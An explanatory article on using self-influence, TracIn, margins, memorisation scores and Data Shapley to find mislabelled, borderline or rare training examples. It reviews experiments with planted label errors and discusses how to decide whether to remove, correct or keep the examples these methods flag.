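Suppose a collection of animal photos includes a cat labelled "dog". All the other cat photos push the model towards "cat" for this picture, and only the picture itself pushes it towards "dog". If we removed the picture from the training set, the model's loss on that label would rise sharply. Removing a correctly labelled cat would raise the loss on that photo much less, because the other cat photos push the model towards the same label.

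For logistic regression, the formulas of Koh and Liang make this precise:

**self-influence = (1 − p)² · (x · H⁻¹ · x)**

Here x is the input and p is the probability the model gives to its label in the dataset. The factor (1 − p)² is large when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. The factor x · H⁻¹ · x is large when the input is unusual, so the other examples do little to constrain the model's prediction for it.

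An alternative that takes much less compute is to sort the examples by loss, which here is −log p. This needs one pass of each example through the model and no gradients, so self-influence is only worth computing if it finds more errors. It may find more because a model partly fits unusual examples, including wrong ones, and their loss then understates how poorly the rest of the data supports their labels. In the five-point fit, the loss on the outlier is 11.5, but it would be 38.7 if the line had been fitted without that point. Self-influence estimates this increase of 27.2, though for such an extreme point it predicts only 10.5.

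The factor x · H⁻¹ · x also raises the self-influence of unusual inputs with correct labels. For example, two invented emails each have p = 0.2 and therefore a loss of 1.6. If x · H⁻¹ · x is 5 for the first and 50 for the second, their self-influences are 3.2 and 32. The second email affects the model more, but that doesn't make its label more likely to be wrong.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers usually test the procedure by corrupting some labels, so that they know which ones are wrong. Koh and Liang did this in 2017 with a spam filter, a logistic regression on the words in 4,147 Enron emails. They flipped 10% of the labels, about 415, and simulated an inspector who worked down a ranked list of the emails, correcting each flipped label they reached. Over 40 repeats with different flips, the inspector needed fewer checks to repair the dataset when the emails were sorted by self-influence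 than when they were sorted by loss or checked at random.

A spam filter of this kind meets the influence function's assumptions. Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on a harder case, a deep image network and the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10. They first trained a model on the correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that this model scored highest. These errors resemble human mistakes more than random changes do, since people are more likely to mislabel a cat as a dog than as a truck.

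The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the 5,000 errors, so an inspector would have found over 4,000 errors in 10,000 checks, compared with about 1,000 by checking at random. Influence functions and representer points each found less than half of the errors in the same number of checks. All three methods used only the network's last layer. Correcting the errors that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

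The mislabelled examples that TracIn found depended on the checkpoint used. In the first 10% of the ranking, an early checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one found more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns different classes at different times, which is a reason to use checkpoints from across the training run.

Later papers often summarise a ranking by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors found against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, so a random ranking scores 0.5. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to 20% of a sample of MNIST digits. Influence functions reached an AUC of between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the Hessian approximation. TracIn with ten checkpoints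 reached 0.997 in 42 seconds, while the older Hessian method took over an hour.

Even when a ranking has a high AUC, an inspector can spend a lot of time checking correct examples. In the same paper, Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the translations of 256 sentences in samples of 4,096. Their best ranking had an AUC of 0.94 but an average precision of 0.54, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Average precision is the share of errors among the examples checked so far, averaged over the points where the inspector finds another error, so it depends heavily on the top of the list. Using only the last three layers of the translation model's decoder lowered average precision to 0.29.

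The 2025 results are more mixed than the early ones. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images. They compared three existing methods with their own, which gradually changes the labels from a reference value to the recorded one and adds up each example's influence along the way. On MNIST, all four methods had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary influence function ran out of memory, and the other three methods had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74. The MNIST figures are lower than those of Schioppa and colleagues, perhaps partly because each correct label has less support from its neighbours in a sample of 1,000 images than in one of about 6,000.

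Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 ImageNet photos. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, TracIn detected the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing, and TRAK with an AUC of 0.60. Both did better on a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. There, TracIn's AUC was 0.71 and TRAK's was 0.80.

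Li and colleagues then gave each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight in the score. They chose the weights to make the highest-scoring examples stand out as far as possible from the rest. This requires no examples of known errors and usually takes under a minute. The weights raised the ResNet-18 figures to 0.61 and 0.68 and both vision transformer figures to about 0.84, so some of the weakness came from weighting all the layers equally.

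| Data and model | Planted errors | Result with self-influence | Random inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, logistic regression | 10%, flipped | Fewer checks than random or loss order | More checks |
| CIFAR-10, deep image network | 10%, most plausible wrong class | TracIn: over 80% found in first 20% | 20% found |
| MNIST sample, small image network | 20%, random | AUC 0.95–0.997 | AUC 0.5 |
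| 1,000 MNIST images, small network | 10%, random | AUC 0.85–0.89 | AUC 0.5 |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 10%, random | AUC 0.68–0.74 | AUC 0.5 |
| 50,000 ImageNet photos, ResNet-18 | 10% | AUC 0.54–0.60; 0.61–0.68 with learned weights | AUC 0.5 |
| 50,000 ImageNet photos, vision transformer | 10% | AUC 0.71–0.80; about 0.84 with learned weights | AUC 0.5 |

Nearly every result beats random inspection, some only slightly. The evidence that these methods beat sorting by loss is much weaker, because only the spam test reported that comparison. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, write that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis than loss. They tested it on models up to a vision transformer trained on photos of food, but didn't compare it with a loss ranking.

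For deep networks, the fairest baseline for TracIn would be the loss at the same checkpoints. TracIn's self-influence adds up the squared lengths of an example's gradients, and badly fitted examples tend to have large gradients, so ranking examples by self-influence or by loss could give quite similar results. Until someone measures the difference on the model in question, a developer has good reason to try the loss first.

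### When the model has memorised the error

A large network can memorise wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 test by Pruthi and colleagues, the network trained on corrupted data reached 99.6% accuracy on its training labels, although a tenth of them were wrong. A mislabelled example that the network has memorised has a small gradient, like any other example it fits well.

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, argue that this undermines self-influence. When the training example and the test case are the same, the two gradients always point in the same direction, so the score reflects only their size. A memorised error can have a smaller gradient than a difficult, correctly labelled example. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 and a difficult correct one 0.9, the factor (1 − p)² is 10,000 times smaller for the error. The H⁻¹ term may offset some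 of the difference, but damping limits how much.

Their experiment used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which received a random class. To find over 80% of the errors, an inspector following the influence function would have had to check 75% of the images, which is barely better than random. Their own method, Forward-INF, needed only 300 checks. (With 400 errors, 300 checks could find at most 75%, so the figure makes sense only if some random classes happened to be the right ones. With ten classes, about 360 real errors would remain, and nearly all of the 300 checks must have found one.)

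Forward-INF takes a few training steps that increase the model's loss on an example and measures how much it rises. Ko and colleagues expect a smaller rise for a clean example, because the model has also learned its label from similar images. For a single tiny step, though, the rise is the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which is the quantity they object to. Any advantage must come from changing the model enough to undo its memorisation of the label.

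The objection is strongest for scores computed only from the finished model. TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the network has memorised the wrong labels, when the gradients of the mislabelled examples are still large. This may explain much of its lead over influence functions on CIFAR-10. Ko and colleagues extend their argument to TracIn, but their detection test compares Forward-INF only with the influence function.

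### Whether the ranking survives retraining

A training example's influence on a test case can change almost completely with the random seed, so a list of examples to clean might be equally arbitrary. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, checked whether self-influence rankings have this problem in language tasks. In one test, they trained LongT5, a language model for long texts, to answer real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset. They then trained a second model with one or more settings changed and compared the two rankings of training examples by self-influence.

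| Difference between the two models | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and initial parameters | 0.78–0.93 | 78–88% |
| 220 million or 770 million parameters | 0.43–0.63 | 42–68% |
| Type of attention (how the model relates distant words) | 0.29–0.59 | 42–61% |

Self-influence is fairly stable when the same kind of model is trained again. On a very noisy set of German–English sentence pairs from the web, the correlation between runs was still 0.73 to 0.90, but the highest-scoring tenths overlapped by only 41–65%, compared with the 10% expected for two random lists. These ranges cover scores computed from the first layers, the last layers and all layers.

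Changing the model considerably changes which examples are flagged. Scores from the last layers were the most stable across repeated runs but the least stable across models, so a team that cleans its data with a small model to save compute can't assume that a larger one would flag the same examples. Bejan and colleagues advise caution when applying scores from one model to another of different capacity.

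Some training procedures add arbitrary variation to influence scores. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and each training step uses a randomly chosen noise level. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the size of an image's gradient depends heavily on that level. The researchers took 500 training images with almost no influence on a test image and recomputed the scores at the noise level with the largest gradient. On average, the images rose 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. Self-influence uses an image's gradient twice, so an image could look like an outlier only because of its noise level.

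### Why real errors are harder to find

Bejan and colleagues also compared planted errors with real ones in Natural Questions. They first shuffled the answers to 10% of the questions. The top 20% of the self-influence ranking contained only 29% of these errors, little better than chance, but the top 30% contained 94%. About two-thirds of the examples in that additional 10% were planted errors. The researchers suspect that other outliers, which were more harmful to the model, ranked higher.

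To test the method on real errors, the researchers used 205 examples that experts had already judged. None of the examples with wrong labels ranked in the top 20%. Most of the real errors had low or middling scores, and examples with a wrong input text were spread almost evenly over the lower 80%. The sample is small, with only about 41 examples in the top 20%, and the researchers counted debatable answers as correct. Still, the method can evidently miss real errors, even though it found 94% of planted errors within the first 30% of its ranking.

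One likely reason is that people repeat their mistakes. If annotators misunderstand a type of question, they give many similar examples the same wrong answer, and those examples reinforce one another in training. Randomly planted errors rarely have similar examples with the same wrong label.

In the five-point fit, adding a second copy of the outlier (5, 1.2) lowers the slope from 1.2 to 0.9. The outlier's self-influence falls from 52.4 to 20.4 for each copy, while that of the valid point (4, 8) rises from 14.9 to 23.2 and becomes the highest. Sorting by loss also wrongly ranks the valid point first, with a loss of 9.7 compared with 5.4 for each outlier. Neither score shows which of two conflicting groups has the wrong labels. Finding systematic errors requires other checks, such as comparing annotators or reviewing a random sample.

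Real errors do sometimes rank highest by self-influence. Zhu and Cangelosi computed self-influence on the original MNIST digits, with no planted errors, and judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. They included threes that looked more like eights, sevens that could pass for fours or nines, and a barely legible two. The method should work best on isolated oddities like these, in a dataset with many clear examples of each digit. It is hard to tell from the top 20 images how many errors rank lower, and the count of 16 includes both wrong labels and bad handwriting.

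This ambiguity is built into the score. Bejan and colleagues list four things that a high self-influence can indicate:

- a wrong label;
- an input with several defensible labels;
- an example from outside the usual range of the data;
- an example that this particular model finds difficult.

Someone has to decide whether to keep an illegible two, while a seven labeled "four" needs a new label. A correctly labeled photo of a rare animal needs no correction, and whether to delete such examples is a separate data curation question.

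Examples with high self-influence need not be isolated from other examples. In a model of Californian house prices, Pruthi and colleagues found the highest self-influence in densely populated areas and the lowest in sparse ones. They considered memorisation reasonable where there are many houses and harmful where there are few. Someone who checked the examples with the highest self-influence first would start in densely populated areas, with no particular reason to expect errors there.

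### What an inspection budget buys

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and there is enough money to inspect 1,000. Recall is the share of all errors that the inspector finds, and precision is the share of inspected examples that are errors. The two are equal here because the number of inspections equals the number of errors.

Inspecting 1,000 examples at random would find about 100 errors, for a recall and precision of 10%. With a detector whose AUC is 0.87, similar to the 2025 results on MNIST, the top 1,000 examples would contain about 500 errors. This assumes that the scores of correct and mislabelled examples follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the inspector never makes a mistake.

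| Assumed detector | Errors found in 1,000 checks | Recall and precision | Errors left in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | 10% | 900 |
| AUC 0.54 | 124 | 12% | 876 |
| AUC 0.73 | 290 | 29% | 710 |
| AUC 0.87 | 500 | 50% | 500 |

At an AUC of 0.87, the ranking saves a lot of work, since finding 500 errors at random would take about 5,000 checks. But it misses half the errors, and half the examples inspected have correct labels. At an AUC of 0.54, it finds only 24 more errors than random checking would, which may not justify computing the scores.

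The bell curves are the weakest assumption. In the Natural Questions test, most of the planted errors ranked just below the top fifth, a pattern that no pair of equal bell curves would produce. A developer can guard against this by using 100 of the 1,000 checks to inspect ten examples from each tenth of the ranking. If the errors cluster in the third tenth, the developer should use the other 900 checks there.

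The error rate also matters. If only 100 of the 10,000 examples have wrong labels, an inspector who uses the whole budget would read 900 correct ones even with a perfect ranking. Working in small batches and stopping when one contains hardly any errors would then make more sense, although the Natural Questions result shows that the remaining data may still contain errors.

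## Finding the examples that shape the decision boundary

Some of the correctly labelled examples near the top of a global ranking are worth finding because the decision boundary would move if the model were retrained without them. Poché and colleagues say that global explanations identify both these examples and outliers. A developer will usually want to keep an example that holds the boundary in the right place and may want to delete an outlier, so it matters whether a ranking distinguishes the two.

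### Support vectors

For a support vector machine (SVM), theory identifies exactly which training examples shape the decision boundary. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two classes with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. These nearest examples are called support vectors, and their distance from the boundary is the margin.

*Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) works through a case with a single measurement, in which the nearest examples of the two classes lie at 2 and 6, so the boundary is at 4, halfway between them. Suppose the classes also have examples at 1 and 7. Deleting either of these leaves the boundary at 4, but deleting the example at 6 moves it to 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7.

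The general result, a theorem in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), is that the classifier's weights are a combination of the support vectors alone:

**w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + … + αₙyₙxₙ**

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and αᵢ is zero for every example beyond the margin. According to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), almost every separable dataset with d measurements per example has at most d support vectors if the boundary passes through the origin. In such a dataset with 100,000 examples and 50 measurements each, you could remove at least 99,950 examples without moving the boundary.

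Deleting a support vector doesn't always move the boundary either. If two examples lie at 6, deleting one leaves the boundary where it was. *An Iterative Geometric Approach to Optimizing Separating Hyperplanes* (2026) notes that some support vectors can be redundant in this way, and that in the extreme case every example in a dataset is a support vector.

Real classes usually overlap, so most SVMs allow some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, but penalize them. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the resulting weights, which are still zero beyond the margin but take the same maximum value for every example inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. A badly mislabelled example therefore gets the same weight as a correct one just inside the margin, so the weights alone can't distinguish the two.

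### Margins in logistic regression

In logistic regression, every example has at least a small effect. An example's signed margin, m = y(θ·x), is the model's raw score for it, counted as positive when the score favours the example's own label. The size of the score is proportional to the example's distance from the boundary. The probability of the wrong label scales the example's gradient. Koh and Liang write this probability as σ(−m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

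| Signed margin | Position | Gradient weight, σ(−m) | Curvature weight, σ(m)·σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Far on the right side | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | On the boundary | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −4 | Far on the wrong side | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The example on the wrong side has about twice the gradient weight of the one on the boundary, and 55 times that of the one on the right side. Self-influence squares these weights to 0.96, 0.25 and 0.0003, which increases the ratios between them. Unless the inputs differ a lot, a gradient-based ranking therefore puts examples on the wrong side first and borderline cases second. A mislabelled photo of a cat can easily outrank a correctly labelled photo of an animal that is hard to classify.

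The last column shows how much each example adds to the curvature of the loss. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that examples near the boundary constrain it most, because a small shift in the boundary would change their classification. The gradient weight measures how strongly an example pulls on the boundary, and the curvature weight measures how strongly it resists a shift. A mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary has a large gradient weight but a small curvature weight.

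Gradients can stop being useful when the classes are fully separable. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a case with a wide margin in which the influence function gave exactly zero for every training example. The representer point method still identified examples near the boundary on both sides.

### Telling borderline examples from outliers

The signed margin is the easiest check. A value near zero indicates a borderline case, while a strongly negative value means the model's prediction differs from the label. Ideally, the margin comes from a model trained without the example, since a flexible model trained on it may have fitted a wrong label.

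A strongly negative margin doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong, so someone has to inspect the label. The remaining check is to remove the example, retrain, and see whether held-out accuracy rises or falls. Removing one example rarely changes accuracy measurably, so it is better to remove a group of similar examples or compare the held-out loss.

| Signed margin | Label on inspection | Held-out accuracy after removal | Likely explanation |
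|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Correct | Falls | Informative borderline case |
| Near zero | Debatable | Hardly changes | Ambiguous input |
| Strongly negative | Wrong | Rises | Labelling error |
| Strongly negative | Correct | Falls | Rare or difficult case that the model needs |

For deep networks, the history of training can help. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly across the classes, in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. A correctly labelled but difficult photo of a mole and a photo of a mole mislabelled as melanoma had almost identical entropy throughout training, so entropy alone couldn't separate them.

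They therefore made the entropy positive when the model's prediction matched the label and negative otherwise, then added up the values over training. Difficult but correctly labelled images tended to start negative and turn positive, while mislabelled ones usually stayed negative. A weakness of the score is that it changes little when the model confidently disagrees with the label. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, but a 99–1 prediction has only 0.06.

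### Where the influential examples lie

In *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, Cui (2026) studied where influential examples tend to lie relative to the decision boundary. The theory covers linear models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a penalty on large weights. Each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and a fixed rule determines its label without error. The number of examples, n, grows in proportion to d, whereas classical theory assumes far more examples than dimensions.

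The influence measure is

**DFBETAᵢ = n · ‖ŵ − ŵ₍ᵢ₎‖²**

where ŵ stands for the fitted weights and ŵ₍ᵢ₎ for the weights after retraining without example i. Removing one example shifts the weights by a distance of roughly 1/√n, so multiplying the squared distance by n keeps the scores on the same scale as the dataset grows.

Cui proves that the distribution of these scores across the training set settles into a fixed shape determined by a few summary numbers, and that each score is approximately a constant times the squared slope of the loss with respect to the model's output for that example. In logistic regression the size of that slope is σ(−m), so ranking by DFBETA is nearly the same as ranking by training loss for large datasets of this kind. Influence scores can improve on loss when some inputs are much more unusual than others, but these Gaussian inputs all have about the same length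 and no preferred direction.

For logistic regression, Cui inferred heuristically from the limiting distribution that average influence falls with distance from the decision boundary. The theorem does not establish this, but simulations with 6,000 examples in 3,000 dimensions agreed with it. At any distance, the examples form a large group with low influence and a small group with high influence. The gap in influence between the groups widens with distance from the boundary, and the high-influence examples are mostly ones the model misclassifies.

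A short calculation explains how the average can fall although misclassified examples far from the boundary have the highest scores. Suppose that the model gives one class a probability of p and that this probability is accurate. The label agrees with that class with probability p, which gives a squared gradient weight of (1 − p)², and disagrees with probability 1 − p, which gives p². The average is

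**p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)**

This average equals the curvature weight, which is 0.25 on the boundary and 0.018 at a raw score of 4. For it to reach 0.25 at a score of 4, about 26% of the labels there would have to differ from the model's predictions, instead of the expected 1.8%. The few examples whose labels do differ still rank above every borderline case.

DFBETA also doesn't quite measure boundary movement. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, doubling all its weights makes it more confident but leaves the boundary in place. The boundary turns only when the direction of the weights changes. With these Gaussian inputs, a turn of 9 degrees changes the classification of 9/180, or 5%, of inputs.

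### Checks on real images and noisy labels

Cui also ran experiments on two image tasks, telling odd from even MNIST digits and diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. For each task, Cui trained a small neural network on one part of the data and used its last hidden layer to compute fixed features for every image. A logistic regression trained on a second part (50,000 digits or 3,000 X-rays) approximated the best boundary well. Cui trained a weaker classifier on just 500 images.

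Cui then added one artificial example at a time to the 500, labelled it using the better boundary, refitted the weaker classifier and measured the change in test error. The examples that reduced the error most lay in roughly the same regions as the high-influence examples in the Gaussian theory. This agreement is encouraging because the experiment used real features and measured accuracy instead of parameter change. But the comparison was only qualitative, and the added examples were points in the feature space rather than real images. Their labels were also correct by construction, so any example misclassified by the weaker classifier was a useful correction rather than a labelling error.

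The theorem doesn't cover noisy labels. In an appendix, Cui extends the formula for the distribution to include them, but only as a conjecture. In linear regression, the conjectured scores grow in proportion to the model's test error, including the noise, so noisier data would raise influence across the whole dataset. The conjecture doesn't establish that the average still falls with distance.

Suppose a well-fitted logistic regression model stays fixed while 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The average squared weight far from the boundary is then about 0.1 instead of nearly zero. This is still less than the 0.25 on the boundary, but flipped examples far from the boundary now fill the top of the ranking. A developer who keeps the top-ranked examples, expecting them to lie near the boundary, would mostly be keeping errors.

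The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, whose loss isn't convex and whose features change during training. The image experiments avoided both problems by keeping the features fixed.

*Deep Support Vectors* (2024) tries to extend the SVM's conditions to deep networks by replacing the linear score with the network's output and allowing more than two classes. Those conditions alone did not produce realistic support vectors, so the method also requires generated inputs to resemble real data.

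### Choosing examples to label

Active learning applies the same ideas before the labels exist. A developer has many unlabelled inputs but can pay for only a few labels, and wants to choose the most useful ones. Margin-based selection works as follows:

1. Label a small random sample and train a classifier on it.
2. Find the unlabelled inputs closest to the classifier's boundary.
3. Have someone label them, and add them to the training set.
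4. Retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Nobody knows yet which inputs are on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method can use only their distance from it, not the signed margin. What matters is therefore the average influence at each distance, and Cui presents the result as support for this method.

For inputs that consist of a single measurement, *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) compares the method to a binary search. If 1,000 inputs lie on a line and the classes meet at one point, about ten well-chosen labels are enough to find the two neighbouring inputs on either side of that point. Ten random labels would typically leave more than 100 inputs between the nearest labelled examples of the two classes.

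### When borderline examples are the wrong ones to prefer

Țifrea and colleagues prove that margin-based selection can do worse than random selection when there are far fewer labels than dimensions. Their result for logistic regression holds even if every label is correct and the selection uses the true boundary. It does require that most of the labelled examples come from margin-based selection and that the classes aren't too far apart.

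Inputs near the boundary contain little information about its direction. Suppose each input has 1,000 Gaussian measurements, only the first of which determines the class, and a simple classifier adds up the inputs of one class and subtracts those of the other. With 100 random examples, the first measurement contributes a total of about 80, while the other 999 produce a random vector about 316 long. The resulting boundary is 76 degrees off and misclassifies 42% of inputs. If the labelled inputs are ten times closer to the true boundary, the first measurement's total falls to 8 and the error rises to 49%, almost the same as guessing.

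In experiments by Țifrea and colleagues, margin-based selection needed far fewer labels than random selection to reach a low error when there were many more labels than dimensions. When labels were scarce, it did worse than random selection, but starting from a larger random sample narrowed the gap.

The quality of the first classifier matters too. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) counts the labels used to train it as part of the total budget, which earlier theoretical work had generally not done. Training the first classifier on too few labels gives a poor boundary, so the selected inputs aren't truly borderline, while using too many leaves few labels for the selected inputs. On a chest X-ray task, error fell and then rose as the first classifier's share of the budget grew.

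Cui and Lu also compared inputs close to the boundary with inputs far from it. When labels were few and the true boundary was known in advance, the distant inputs gave better results. But when some of those few labels had to be used to train the first classifier, the close inputs did better, because distant inputs reinforced that classifier's mistakes. In another setting, a mixture of close and distant inputs beat either alone.

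The best examples to label can also depend on when mistakes matter. In *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026), a learner receives inputs one at a time and either requests a label or makes a prediction for each. When only final accuracy counted and labels were limited, the best schedule found skipped the inputs closest to the decision boundary and those furthest from it. The training rule makes larger updates for misclassified inputs further from the boundary, so the closest ones barely change the model. When every mistake during learning counted, requesting labels for the closest inputs worked best, because the model was most likely to get those wrong.

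Labels near the boundary are also often less reliable. Țifrea and colleagues point out that when the classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds, label noise concentrates there, so margin-based selection tends to pick many noisy examples. It can also pick near-duplicates. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes how this selection method tends to oversample one stretch of the boundary and leave others unexplored. Adding inputs from the whole range of the data reduces this risk.

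In a neural network, even an accurate distance from the boundary may be a poor guide to which examples are worth labelling. Cui and colleagues assumed the true classification rule was known and worked out which inputs a two-layer network should request labels for to minimise the immediate combined penalty for mistakes and labels. In an example with two hidden units, these inputs barely overlapped with those whose output was closest to the boundary.

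## Deciding which examples to remove, correct or keep

Labelling errors, borderline cases and rare but correct examples can all have high self-influence, because it measures how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example, not whether the example improves the model. The sign of an example's influence on a validation set does show whether it helps or hurts performance on that set, but the sign can change with a different validation set.

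To get from a ranking to a decision, a developer can:

1. Choose a target, meaning the cases on which the model should do well and a measure of success.
2. Score the training examples and inspect some from every part of the ranking.
3. Group the inspected examples by kind, and decide whether to remove, correct, keep or reweight each group.
4. Retrain with that change, and also with a random change of the same size, using several seeds.
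5. Compare the resulting models on held-out cases that played no part in the scoring.

Removing a third of a dataset usually lowers accuracy whichever third it is, so the drop means little until one compares it with the drop from removing a random third.

### Rare examples that the model needs

A photo collection may contain only one picture of a bobsled from behind. The model has to memorise its label, so the picture gets a high self-influence, as a labelling error would. But memorising it could help with a similar view later. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested how much models gain in this way. They defined memorisation by accuracy instead of loss:

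**mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)**

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Measuring them directly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about 100 retrainings per image, or 5 million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang's estimator needs only a few thousand:

1. Train many models, each on a random 70% of the data.
2. For each training image, separate the models that trained on it from those that didn't.
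3. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the image from the first group's.

They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photos in 100 classes. About 2,800 of the models trained on any given photo, and the other 1,200 didn't. If 98% of the first group and 10% of the second classify the photo correctly, its memorisation score is 0.88. If step 3 uses a test photo instead, the result is the training photo's influence on that test photo, so the same models give both global and local scores.

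On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The removed images included mislabelled ones, whose removal probably helped, so this modest gap may understate how much the rare, correctly labelled images help accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training photos that raised accuracy on a test photo of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, which covered 888 test photos, and 774 of those test photos were paired with only one training photo. Removing the training photos in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss was on the 888 test photos, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

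That figure probably overstates the benefit. Feldman and Zhang picked the training photos for their effect on certain test photos and then measured the loss on the same test set, so these training photos would probably matter less on a new test set. Also, fewer than a fifth of the pairs they found across their datasets had an influence above 0.4, and the two photos in those pairs were almost always near-duplicates or part of the same series. The ImageNet comparison avoids the first problem because memorisation scores don't depend on the test set.

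The results fit Feldman's earlier theory. If rare cases make up a large share of the data, a learning algorithm often can't distinguish a useful rare example from a wrong label, since neither has similar examples to support it. The most accurate models then have to memorise both. A rule that deletes examples with high self-influence would therefore do the most damage to groups with few examples. A person looking at the photo can often tell whether the example is rare or mislabelled.

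Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, retraining only the network's last layer on features learned from the full dataset. They found 38 photos with a memorisation score above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers. A developer who relies on last-layer scores from a finished model could miss many of the rare examples worth keeping.

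### Why the validation set matters

Validation-averaged influence is a training example's average influence over m validation cases. The influence formula is linear in the test gradient, so one can average the gradients first:

**(1/m) · Σ_v (g_v · H⁻¹ · g_i) = ḡ_val · H⁻¹ · g_i**

Here ḡ_val is the average validation gradient, which is also the gradient of the average validation loss. The score therefore measures the example's influence on a single quantity, the model's average loss on the chosen validation cases. A ranking by this score is a local explanation of that loss, although it may look global.

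Suppose that 90% of the validation cases for the five-point fit are (6, 12) and 10% are (6, 2.4). The outlier (5, 1.2) then has an average influence of −50.2, the lowest of the five points. If the proportions are reversed, its average influence is +50.2, the highest.

Even with a fixed target, a negative score doesn't always justify removal. With a 75/25 split, the outlier scores −31.4, but deleting it leaves the average validation loss unchanged at 11.5. Deletion raises the slope from 1.2 to 2, past the 1.6 that minimizes the validation loss. Reducing the outlier's weight to about 0.35 instead gives a slope of 1.6 and lowers the loss to 8.6.

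### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out effects and influence functions measure what an example adds when all the others are present. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced in *What is your data worth?*, also counts what it adds to smaller datasets. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in random order, retraining after each addition and crediting each example with the change in performance. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

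**φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)**

The sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, it is the only formula that meets three conditions:

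- An example that never changes performance has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference have equal values.
- If overall performance is a sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

The exact calculation would require training a model on every possible subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples and, in each order, stop adding examples once performance is close to that of the full dataset.

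Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley values on models that predict disease from UK Biobank records. With 1,000 training patients, removing those with the highest values quickly lowered accuracy, while removing those with the lowest values raised it. They also calculated values for whole health centres, and Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the general population, but in the Nottingham data, patients with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this explains the negative value. If so, the Nottingham records could be correct, and a model intended for Nottingham patients might need them.

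An example's Shapley value also depends on the learning algorithm and the rest of the training data. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out that the definition assumes one fixed dataset, so adding data can change the values of existing examples.

### When Shapley values choose no better than chance

Keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values can fail badly when some of them are redundant. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test set divided equally among sources A, B and C. A model gets a source's cases right only if it has trained on data from that source.

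In one scenario, each of three owners has data from a different source, and the data from any two owners gives an accuracy of 2/3. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both have data from sources A and B, while owner 3 has data from source C. Combining the data from owners 1 and 2 still gives 2/3, but combining the data from owners 1 and 3 gives 100%. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so a buyer can't use these values to choose which pair's data to buy.

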